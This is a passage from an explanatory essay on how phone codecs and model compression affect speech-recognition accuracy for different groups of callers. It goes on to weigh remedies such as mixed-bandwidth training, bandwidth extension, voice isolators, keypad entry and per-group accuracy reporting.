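| G.729A | 8 kbit/s | 1.06 |
| Opus | 8 kbit/s | 0.87 |
| Opus | 12 kbit/s | 0.61 |
| Opus | 24 kbit/s | 0.23 |

A d of 1.2 means that a randomly chosen man's recording scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's about four times in five, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve. With μ-law G.711, the speaker's sex explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. Race, education, age and dialect region each explained under 2% with any codec, and usually under 1%. By this measure, phone codecs do not serve less educated speakers or any racial group much worse than others.

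Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that engineers tuned the telephone codecs to men's voices. That could be true of G.729A, which relies on a model of the voice, but G.711 has no such model. The narrow band is a likelier cause, because it removes more of some consonants, such as "sh", from women's speech than from men's. The gap between men and women also nearly disappears with Opus at 24 kbit/s, which can carry a much wider band.

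*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, cites the codec result as an example of an engineering choice that seems neutral but has discriminatory effects. That conclusion is premature for speech recognition, because the codec experiment did not test a recogniser and predicted sound quality is a weak guide to recognition errors.

On clear audio, speech recognizers also made fewer errors for women than for men in some tests. On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 3.1% for women and 6.8% for men, and Whisper large-v3 had 6.8% and 9.0%. On Common Voice, the rates for women and men were almost equal. Koenecke and colleagues also found higher error rates for men, especially Black men, at 41% compared with 30% for Black women. If phone lines reduced accuracy more for women than for men, they might therefore narrow an existing gap in some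 groups and create one in others.

Whether phone audio widens the accuracy gap between women and men would be worth testing on real recognisers, because women in poorer countries are less likely than men to own a smartphone and may depend more on ordinary calls. TIMIT includes transcripts and labels each speaker's sex, so the codec experiment could be extended to test this just by running its output audio through a recogniser.

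### Small models for cheap phones

A cheap phone could also widen gaps without changing the sound, if an app on it uses a compressed model. Developers can compress a model by pruning, which replaces many of its numerical settings with zeros; by quantization, which stores each setting with fewer bits; or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate it.

In their later paper, Ginjala and colleagues tested how such compression affects different groups by pruning half the settings of Whisper large-v3 and running it on Fair-Speech. WER rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers, the best-served group, and hardly changed for white speakers. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from about 6.5 points to nearly 14.

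If correcting one error takes five seconds, Black speakers would spend 30 seconds more than Asian speakers on corrections for each minute of speech before pruning, and 64 seconds more after it. The five seconds is an assumption, but the gap would grow by 111% whatever figure was used. A decoding method that considers several possible transcripts at once reduced this increase to 86%, but required roughly twice as much computation.

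Whisper large-v3 has about 1.5 billion settings, which is a lot for a cheap phone, so its smaller relatives matter more here. For these, the choice of measure changes the conclusion:

| Version of Whisper, after pruning | Change in the max/min ratio | Change in the gap between Black and Asian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −34% | +24% |
| Small | −2% | +52% |
| Medium | +35% | +88% |
| Large-v3 | +58% | +111% |

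Pruning the base model left Black speakers further behind, but it raised WER so much for everyone that the ratio fell, making the model look fairer by that measure. The researchers do not know why pruning harms some groups more. Their best guess is that it removes settings the model rarely uses, including many it needs for kinds of speech that were scarce in its training data.

Quantization to 4 bits caused a different problem in Whisper tiny, the smallest model and the most plausible one for a basic smartphone. With one method, the share of transcripts with runaway repetition or excessive length rose sharply for several West African accents. It went from about 8 transcripts to 41 among 648 recordings with a Yoruba accent, and from 3 to 20 among 66 with a Kanuri accent. This method caused a significant rise in seven of 62 accents, while another 4-bit method did so in only one. Quantization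 to 8 bits had almost no effect on any group. Distillation usually reduced the ratio between groups, but overall WER rose in every comparison.

All of this concerns recordings that never crossed a phone line, and nobody has tested whether compressing a recogniser and using phone audio make each other's effects worse. On an ordinary call, Grace would face the risk from compression only if the bank compressed its recogniser to save money. Someone using an offline app on a cheap smartphone is more likely to face it, even in a quiet room with a good microphone.

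## Ways to reduce the loss

At least one company has corrected much of the accuracy loss on phone audio for its own phone agent, using 77 hours of phone speech and a single graphics processor. This is an exception to the argument's third premise, that deployed systems leave the loss uncorrected. Several other remedies are less reliable, and software that makes a noisy call sound better to people can make the transcript worse.

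### Training on both kinds of speech

A recogniser trained at one sampling rate can fail badly at another, according to *Research on Modeling Units of Transformer Transducer for Mandarin Speech Recognition* (2020). A company could avoid this by reducing all its audio to 8,000 samples a second, but callers with wideband connections would lose the benefit of the higher rate. Mixed-bandwidth training produces one recogniser that handles both narrowband and wideband audio.

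The early work at Microsoft aimed to improve wideband recognisers, not to help phone callers. Wideband recordings were expensive to collect and phone speech was cheap, so Seltzer and Acero (2007), in *Training Wideband Acoustic Models Using Mixed-Bandwidth Training Data for Speech Recognition*, used both. They converted the phone speech to 16,000 samples a second and measured its energy in 40 frequency bands. The lowest 4 bands and the highest 13 fell outside the phone band. They treated those 17 as unknown, because treating them as silent would have trained the recogniser on many "s" sounds with no high-frequency hiss.

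Their method estimates the unknown bands from the ones the phone line carries. With one band of each kind, the estimate would be

estimated upper = average upper + b × (measured lower − average lower)

The averages and the slope b come from wideband recordings of similar sounds. Suppose hisses average 50 decibels in the lower band and 60 in the upper, and each extra decibel in the lower band usually comes with 0.8 in the upper. A hiss that measures 45 decibels on a phone call then gives

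60 + 0.8 × (45 − 50) = 56 decibels

The method also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, so that training relies less on the doubtful ones. An earlier version by the same researchers treated the estimates as real measurements and did worse, especially when wideband speech was scarce.

One study tested mixed training, which combines wideband and phone-filtered speech, on 12 hours of newspaper sentences read aloud. A recogniser trained on all 12 hours in wideband had a word error rate of 10.4%. When less than about 2.4 hours of wideband speech was available, ordinary training did better with 12 hours of phone-filtered speech than with the wideband speech alone. Mixed training beat both. On average, it closed 31% of the gap between the better ordinary method and full wideband training, or 55% after a final adjustment to the wideband recordings. But the phone speech was simulated and all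 the test speech was wideband, so the experiment does not show whether phone callers would benefit.

Li, Yu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Improving wideband speech recognition using mixed-bandwidth training data in CD-DNN-HMM* (2012). These networks can often learn to handle empty frequency bands without explicitly estimating the missing content. *Bandwidth Embeddings for Mixed-bandwidth Speech Recognition* (2019) adds an input that indicates which bandwidth the network is receiving.

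IBM's researchers tried the simplest approach on a large scale in *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). They converted 2,300 hours of phone speech to 16,000 samples a second, mixed it with 1,150 hours of wideband speech and trained one network on everything. The figures are average WERs on four wideband and four phone test sets:

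| Training speech | Wideband tests | Phone tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wideband only | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| Phone only | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Both, at 16,000 samples a second (larger network) | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| Both, at 8,000 samples a second | 21.3% | 18.0% |
| Wideband only, reduced to 8,000 samples a second | 20.1% | 25.0% |

The mixed recogniser nearly matched the wideband specialist on wideband speech and slightly beat the phone specialist on phone speech. More surprisingly, the recogniser in the last row, which had trained at the right sampling rate but without any phone calls, did no better on phone speech than the ordinary wideband one. The 7-point improvement from phone training must therefore have come mostly from features of the calls other than sampling rate, such as their subjects, conversational style, handsets and codecs.

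Lowering the sampling rate is the cheapest way to prepare a recogniser for phone audio. *Practical Conformer* (2023), a Google paper, describes generating training speech at 8,000 and 16,000 samples a second with equal probability. This method needs no new recordings, but IBM's result suggests it may not be enough for real calls.

Training audio is closer to a real call when it also imitates the phone codecs. *Where Words Begin and End* tests this with a model that marks when words start and stop. Trained on clean audio alone, the model had an average timing error of 10.4 milliseconds on clean speech and 16.5 to 17.8 through six phone codecs. After training with half the clips sent through simulated phone lines, the codecs added less than a millisecond of error, and results on clean speech were no worse. AMR, which was not in the training, still gave errors of about 13 milliseconds. Adding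 AMR to the training barely reduced them, so the remaining loss was probably damage that no training could repair. Timing also improved less on real phone lines than on simulated ones.

### A repaired phone agent in Thailand

Botnoi, a Thai company that builds phone agents, combined simulated and real calls to train a speech recogniser. *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (Boonpramuk, Voravuthikunchai and Bunyang, 2026) describes how the company first trained Canary, a small public recogniser from Nvidia, in Thai on 1,593 hours of public recordings. The company then added 25 hours of hand-transcribed calls that consenting staff had made to its live agent.

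For another 52 hours, a chatbot told people what to say and they replied with voice messages. Because the company had written the sentences, it needed no transcribers. It converted these messages to μ-law, the G.711 format, and added background noise. The table gives character error rates, since Thai does not put spaces between words:

| Recogniser | Clear read Thai | Thai phone speech |
|---|---|---|
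| Whisper large-v3 | 7.25% | 48.44% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.92% | 19.68% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 3.46% | 13.42% |
| Botnoi, before phone training | 4.66% | 23.31% |
| Botnoi, after phone training | – | 9.04% |

Phone training removed 61% of Botnoi's errors on phone speech. Among the commercial systems, ElevenLabs was the best on clear speech, but Google made about a third fewer errors than ElevenLabs on the phone recordings. A bank that chose a recogniser from published scores on clear speech could easily pick the wrong one for phone calls.

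The improvement may be smaller for real customers because the test recordings came from the same collection as the training speech, and the speakers were staff and other recruited participants. The recogniser may have learned the kinds of sentences people say to the agent as well as the sound of the line.

Botnoi recorded another 104 hours of names and addresses over telephone connections, which cut the error rate on such speech from 16.98% to 3.78%, but the error rate on general phone speech rose from 9.04% to 10.89%. That would be a good trade for a delivery company, but a helpline that takes open questions might prefer the earlier version.

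All this training ran on one graphics processor. The finished recogniser can transcribe an hour of audio in about six seconds, so it is also cheap to run. Collecting speech is the expensive part, particularly for a language with few public recordings.

Botnoi's result makes the third premise at least partly false for some services. Godambe and colleagues' recogniser likewise made fewer than half as many errors as Google's telephony model on their Indian calls, and Marilign and colleagues reduced errors on simulated Amharic calls. But most of the loss would remain if a small organisation connected its Thai phone line to an unmodified copy of Whisper. How well the service works for Grace therefore depends on whether her bank has paid to train a recogniser on phone speech in her language, or bought one from someone who has.

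### Guessing the missing frequencies

Bandwidth extension leaves the recogniser alone and changes the audio, by estimating the missing high frequencies from the low ones. The added frequencies cannot contain new evidence about what the caller said. Let W be the words, X the phone audio and Y the extended audio. The software makes Y from X without hearing the caller again, so

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

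Bandwidth extension can still help if the recogniser makes poor use of the phone audio. An extreme case is clear English speech reduced to 4,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 2,000 Hz. DeepSpeech, the older recogniser, had a WER of 90% on this audio. Its WER fell to about 13.6% after extension by either of two systems, *CIS-BWE* and *UDSS-BWE* (2026). Most of the words must have been recoverable from the lower frequencies, but DeepSpeech had not learned to recover them. Training it on such audio might have worked as well.

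In *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition*, IBM's researchers first trained a bandwidth extension network to reproduce the true upper frequencies as closely as possible, but it did not improve recognition in a pilot test. They then trained another network to adjust phone audio so that a fixed wideband recogniser would identify the right speech sounds. This lowered WER on the phone tests from 25.0% to 18.6%, though mixed training did better, at 17.4%. Adding bandwidth extension to mixed training brought no consistent further gain.

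The successful network was trained on transcribed phone calls, so it could learn to compensate for much more than missing frequencies. In effect, it fine-tuned the recogniser without altering the recogniser's own settings. Training the network still requires access to those settings, which a bank that rents speech recognition over the internet usually doesn't have.

Phone codecs make extension harder, because the software has to work from frequencies that are themselves distorted. Sivaraman, Vidwans and Khoury, in *Speech Bandwidth Expansion For Speaker Recognition On Telephony Audio*, included codecs when they tested software that identifies who is speaking:

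| Audio | Software trained on wideband | Software also trained on extended phone audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original wideband | 6.22% | 5.68% |
| Phone-like, ordinary conversion | 17.54% | 10.70% |
| Phone-like, with extension | 15.60% | 9.66% |

Extension alone recovered about a sixth of the accuracy lost with phone-like audio, and training recovered much more. On real phone calls, extension reduced the wideband-trained software's error rate only from 21.25% to 20.31%. Recognising voices is a different task from recognising words, but training also helped more than extension in IBM's results.

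*DNN-based speech bandwidth expansion and its application to adding high-frequency missing features* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways extension can fail. The guessed frequencies may not join smoothly with the real ones, their loudness may be wrong, or the caller's speech may differ from anything in the training recordings. Similar faults might explain why restoration made Hindi recognition worse in the tests by Basu and colleagues. Extension is therefore mainly useful when a company can't retrain its recogniser, and the company should test it on real calls first.

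### Cleaning a noisy call

When someone calls from a market, ordinary noise suppression removes traffic noise but keeps the voice of the trader at the next stall, because that is speech too. A voice isolator is designed to keep only the caller's voice. *The Voice on the Line* describes one for call centres that identifies the caller from the loudest three seconds of the call so far.

To test it on phone audio, the paper's author imitated the line that a working agent receives, including the faint noise above the speech band. With six noisy calls, Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser got this many of the callers' words right:

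| Audio sent to the recogniser | Caller's words right |
|---|---|
| Phone line, no isolator | 220 |
| Wide line, isolator | 204 |
| Phone line, isolator | 120 |
| Phone line, isolator after a low-pass filter | 170 |

The isolator removed some of the caller's speech along with the noise. It removed far more speech on the phone line, though quiet phone calls lost little. The narrow band caused most of the extra loss. The faint high-frequency noise did no harm by itself but made the narrow band's effect worse, because the isolator had never trained on narrowband speech with any sound above that band. A low-pass filter that removed everything above 3,800 Hz recovered half of the 100 lost words, and it discarded no speech because the line had left none at those frequencies.

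Six calls is a very small sample, and all six used a line modelled on one recording. The author also trained the isolator further on simulated phone lines. On new calls, this did not help in noisy conditions, but it raised the number of correct words in quiet ones from 428 to 466.

Counting only the caller's correct words also understates the benefit of an isolator, which is mainly meant to remove other people's words. Across nine test sets, mostly of people talking near each other, a larger version lowered the average error rate from 46.76% to 14.77%. Grace's bank might reasonably use an isolator if her neighbour's words often ended up in her transcript.

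Phone agents stop talking when they detect speech, so noise can also interrupt them. In tests with simulated callers, noise interrupted the agent 2.77 times per minute of its speech with no filter and 1.05 times with the larger isolator. But the isolator raised Whisper's WER on the callers' turns from 7.4% to 13.4%. An agent could use the isolated audio to decide when the caller is speaking and the original audio to work out what the caller said. That might still prevent many of the interruptions without losing as many words.

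Noise suppression can do similar harm. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) applied one popular program to 500 mock medical consultations, with and without added noise. It made four modern recognisers less accurate in all 40 tests, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With loud background noise, Whisper's error rate was 8.8% on the noisy recordings and 25.8% on the cleaned ones. The program's designers had optimised it for how speech sounds to people, and Whisper had already learned to handle a good deal of noise.

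These were not phone calls, and another program might do better. But a company should compare transcripts before and after cleaning, separately for different groups of callers. Chondhekar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rai and others that found noise removal can introduce or enlarge differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

### Wideband from end to end

The only way to give the recogniser the true upper frequencies is to avoid removing them. This requires several organisations to cooperate:

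| Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Caller | Use a phone that supports wideband calls |
| Caller's operator | Enable wideband calls and pass them on without converting them to narrowband |
| Company that supplies the bank's number | Accept wideband calls from other networks |
| Voice-agent platform or call centre | Accept a wideband codec and keep all 16,000 samples a second |
| Bank | Use a recogniser that works well with wideband speech |

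The bank has no control over Grace's phone or her network operator, but it can choose its recogniser, its platform and the supplier of its phone number. It can also train a recogniser on narrowband calls without anyone else's help.

Current practice still seems to favour narrowband, since the working agent in *The Voice on the Line* receives narrowband audio. Platforms may differ, and a product's stated sampling rate is not enough to identify a wideband connection, because narrowband audio can also be converted to 16,000 samples a second. A bank can check by calling its own number from a wideband phone, saying a few words with "s" in them and examining the recording. The connection is wideband if the hiss of each "s" continues above 4,000 Hz, but steady faint noise in that range does not show that it is.

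Wideband calling would probably help better-off callers first, since they are more likely to have recent phones. Suppose it lowers WER by 3 points and reaches 60% of their calls but only 20% of poorer people's. The gap between the two groups would grow by

(0.6 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.2 points

Both groups would still get better service than before. A bank that cares about the gap should keep improving narrowband recognition while wideband spreads, rather than wait for old phones to go out of use.

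### Pressing keys instead of speaking

Services can avoid some recognition errors by letting callers type information such as account numbers instead of saying it. Each key has a pair of tones that fit inside the phone band, and networks can also send key presses as data, so a narrow band does little harm to typed numbers.

Pressing keys can also be easier for callers than speaking. Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, tested phone menus with 45 farmers in Gujarat, India, some of whom spoke their choices while others pressed keys. Those using keys completed significantly more tasks, improved more between the first task and the last, and reported less difficulty.

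The advantage of keypad input over speech was greatest among farmers under 30 and those with less than an eighth-grade education. This conflicts with the common assumption that speech suits people with little schooling best. A caller who cannot read a text message may still know the digits on a keypad.

The speech system was very limited by today's standards. In an example from their talk, Patel and colleagues show a caller asking for the question menu in a whole sentence. The system replies that it accepts only single words. Modern recognisers can handle the sentence, so much of the old disadvantage may have gone. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a current recogniser, preferably with the farmers' own phones and in their usual surroundings.

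Keypads would still be useful even if recognition improved. A service should let callers speak their requests, because a menu can't cover every question a farmer might have about a sick cow. It should also let them type numbers, because the ten digits fit on a keypad and a wrong one can send money to a stranger. This might suit Grace better than Daniel, who has to take his smartphone from his ear and open the on-screen keypad.

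### Checking what the caller said

If Grace prefers to say the amount, the bank can read it back before sending the money. If the recogniser gets 5% of amounts wrong and callers notice nine in ten of those mistakes, this check would cut wrong payments from 50 to 5 in every 1,000 transfers. At six seconds each, the 1,000 checks would use 100 minutes of airtime, or a little over two minutes for each wrong payment they prevent.

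The wording of the check matters because the bank's voice travels over the same phone line. "Fifteen" and "fifty" may be as hard for Grace to tell apart as they were for the recogniser. Reading the amount as "five, zero shillings" makes the difference much clearer.

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents a system that asks people to repeat only the words it has probably misrecognised, which is less tedious than checking everything they say. It quotes the words on either side of the doubtful ones and asks what came between them. In recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this lowered the word error rate (WER) by up to 24% in relative terms.

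The system was trained by comparing a recogniser's output from a distant microphone with its output from one close to the speaker, and it learned to flag errors that cleaner audio would correct. This works if people can repeat themselves under better conditions, but Grace's second attempt would cross the same line, so repeating would mainly help with words damaged by lost packets. For phone services, developers should train such a system on pairs of attempts over the same kind of line, so that it learns which errors a repeat can fix.

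Even in the original tests, the system found only 10% to 49% of all errors, depending on the recordings, when it was set so that 70% of the word pieces it flagged were real errors. This may be good enough for a general question about farming, but it is a poor safeguard for a payment. The bank should therefore confirm every amount, whatever the software's confidence score.

Some callers will still fail and need a person. In the earlier account-number example, 6.5% of callers on a poor line failed three times, compared with 0.6% on a good one. If 1,000 people a day called on the poor line and each failed call took a member of staff three minutes, the bank would need

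1,000 × 0.065 × 3 = 195 minutes

or just over three hours of staff time a day. That is affordable for many banks, and keypad entry would reduce it. Transferring callers after the second failure would save them some airtime, as would ringing them back instead of keeping them on hold. The member of staff should also see what the caller has already entered, or Grace will have to start again.

### What a provider should report

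A bank cannot tell whether any of these remedies has worked for poorer callers from its overall WER. It should publish separate results for each kind of line, handset and caller:

| Breakdown | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Line: codec, narrowband or wideband, packet loss | Records of the call and checks on the audio |
| Handset: basic phone or smartphone, and model if known | Questions to a sample of callers |
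| Caller: income, language, sex and age | Questions to the same sample, with consent |

For each group, the bank should report the number of callers, the word error rate, the share of amounts and account numbers recognized correctly, and the shares of callers who completed their task, reached a person, or hung up. It should include unclear recordings, since leaving them out would hide the worst service. If it uses an isolator or noise suppressor, it should report results with and without it.

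A reliable comparison needs many callers. With the 15-point spread between speakers that Herron and colleagues use, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups requires about

2 × 7.84 × 15² / 3² = 392 callers in each

A large bank could manage this, but a savings co-operative with 280 members could not. The co-operative could instead send the same recordings through several simulated phone lines, which requires far fewer people because each speaker is compared only with themselves. Small organisations could also share the cost of a common test.

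Existing reports provide parts of this information. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* gives results for 14 English accents and finds large gaps between the best and worst, even for recognisers with good average scores. Godambe and colleagues report results for agents and customers separately. Botnoi collected speech on many handsets, but Boonpramuk and colleagues give only one overall phone result for each recogniser. None of the three breaks down errors by line, handset and income together.

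It is unclear whether any regulator requires such figures. General laws on discrimination or access to services might apply to a phone line that regularly fails poor customers, but a regulator would first need evidence of those failures. Public bodies can act without a new rule. For example, a benefits office can make these figures a condition of its contract with a speech-recognition company, and can ask to test the system on calls from basic phones before it pays.
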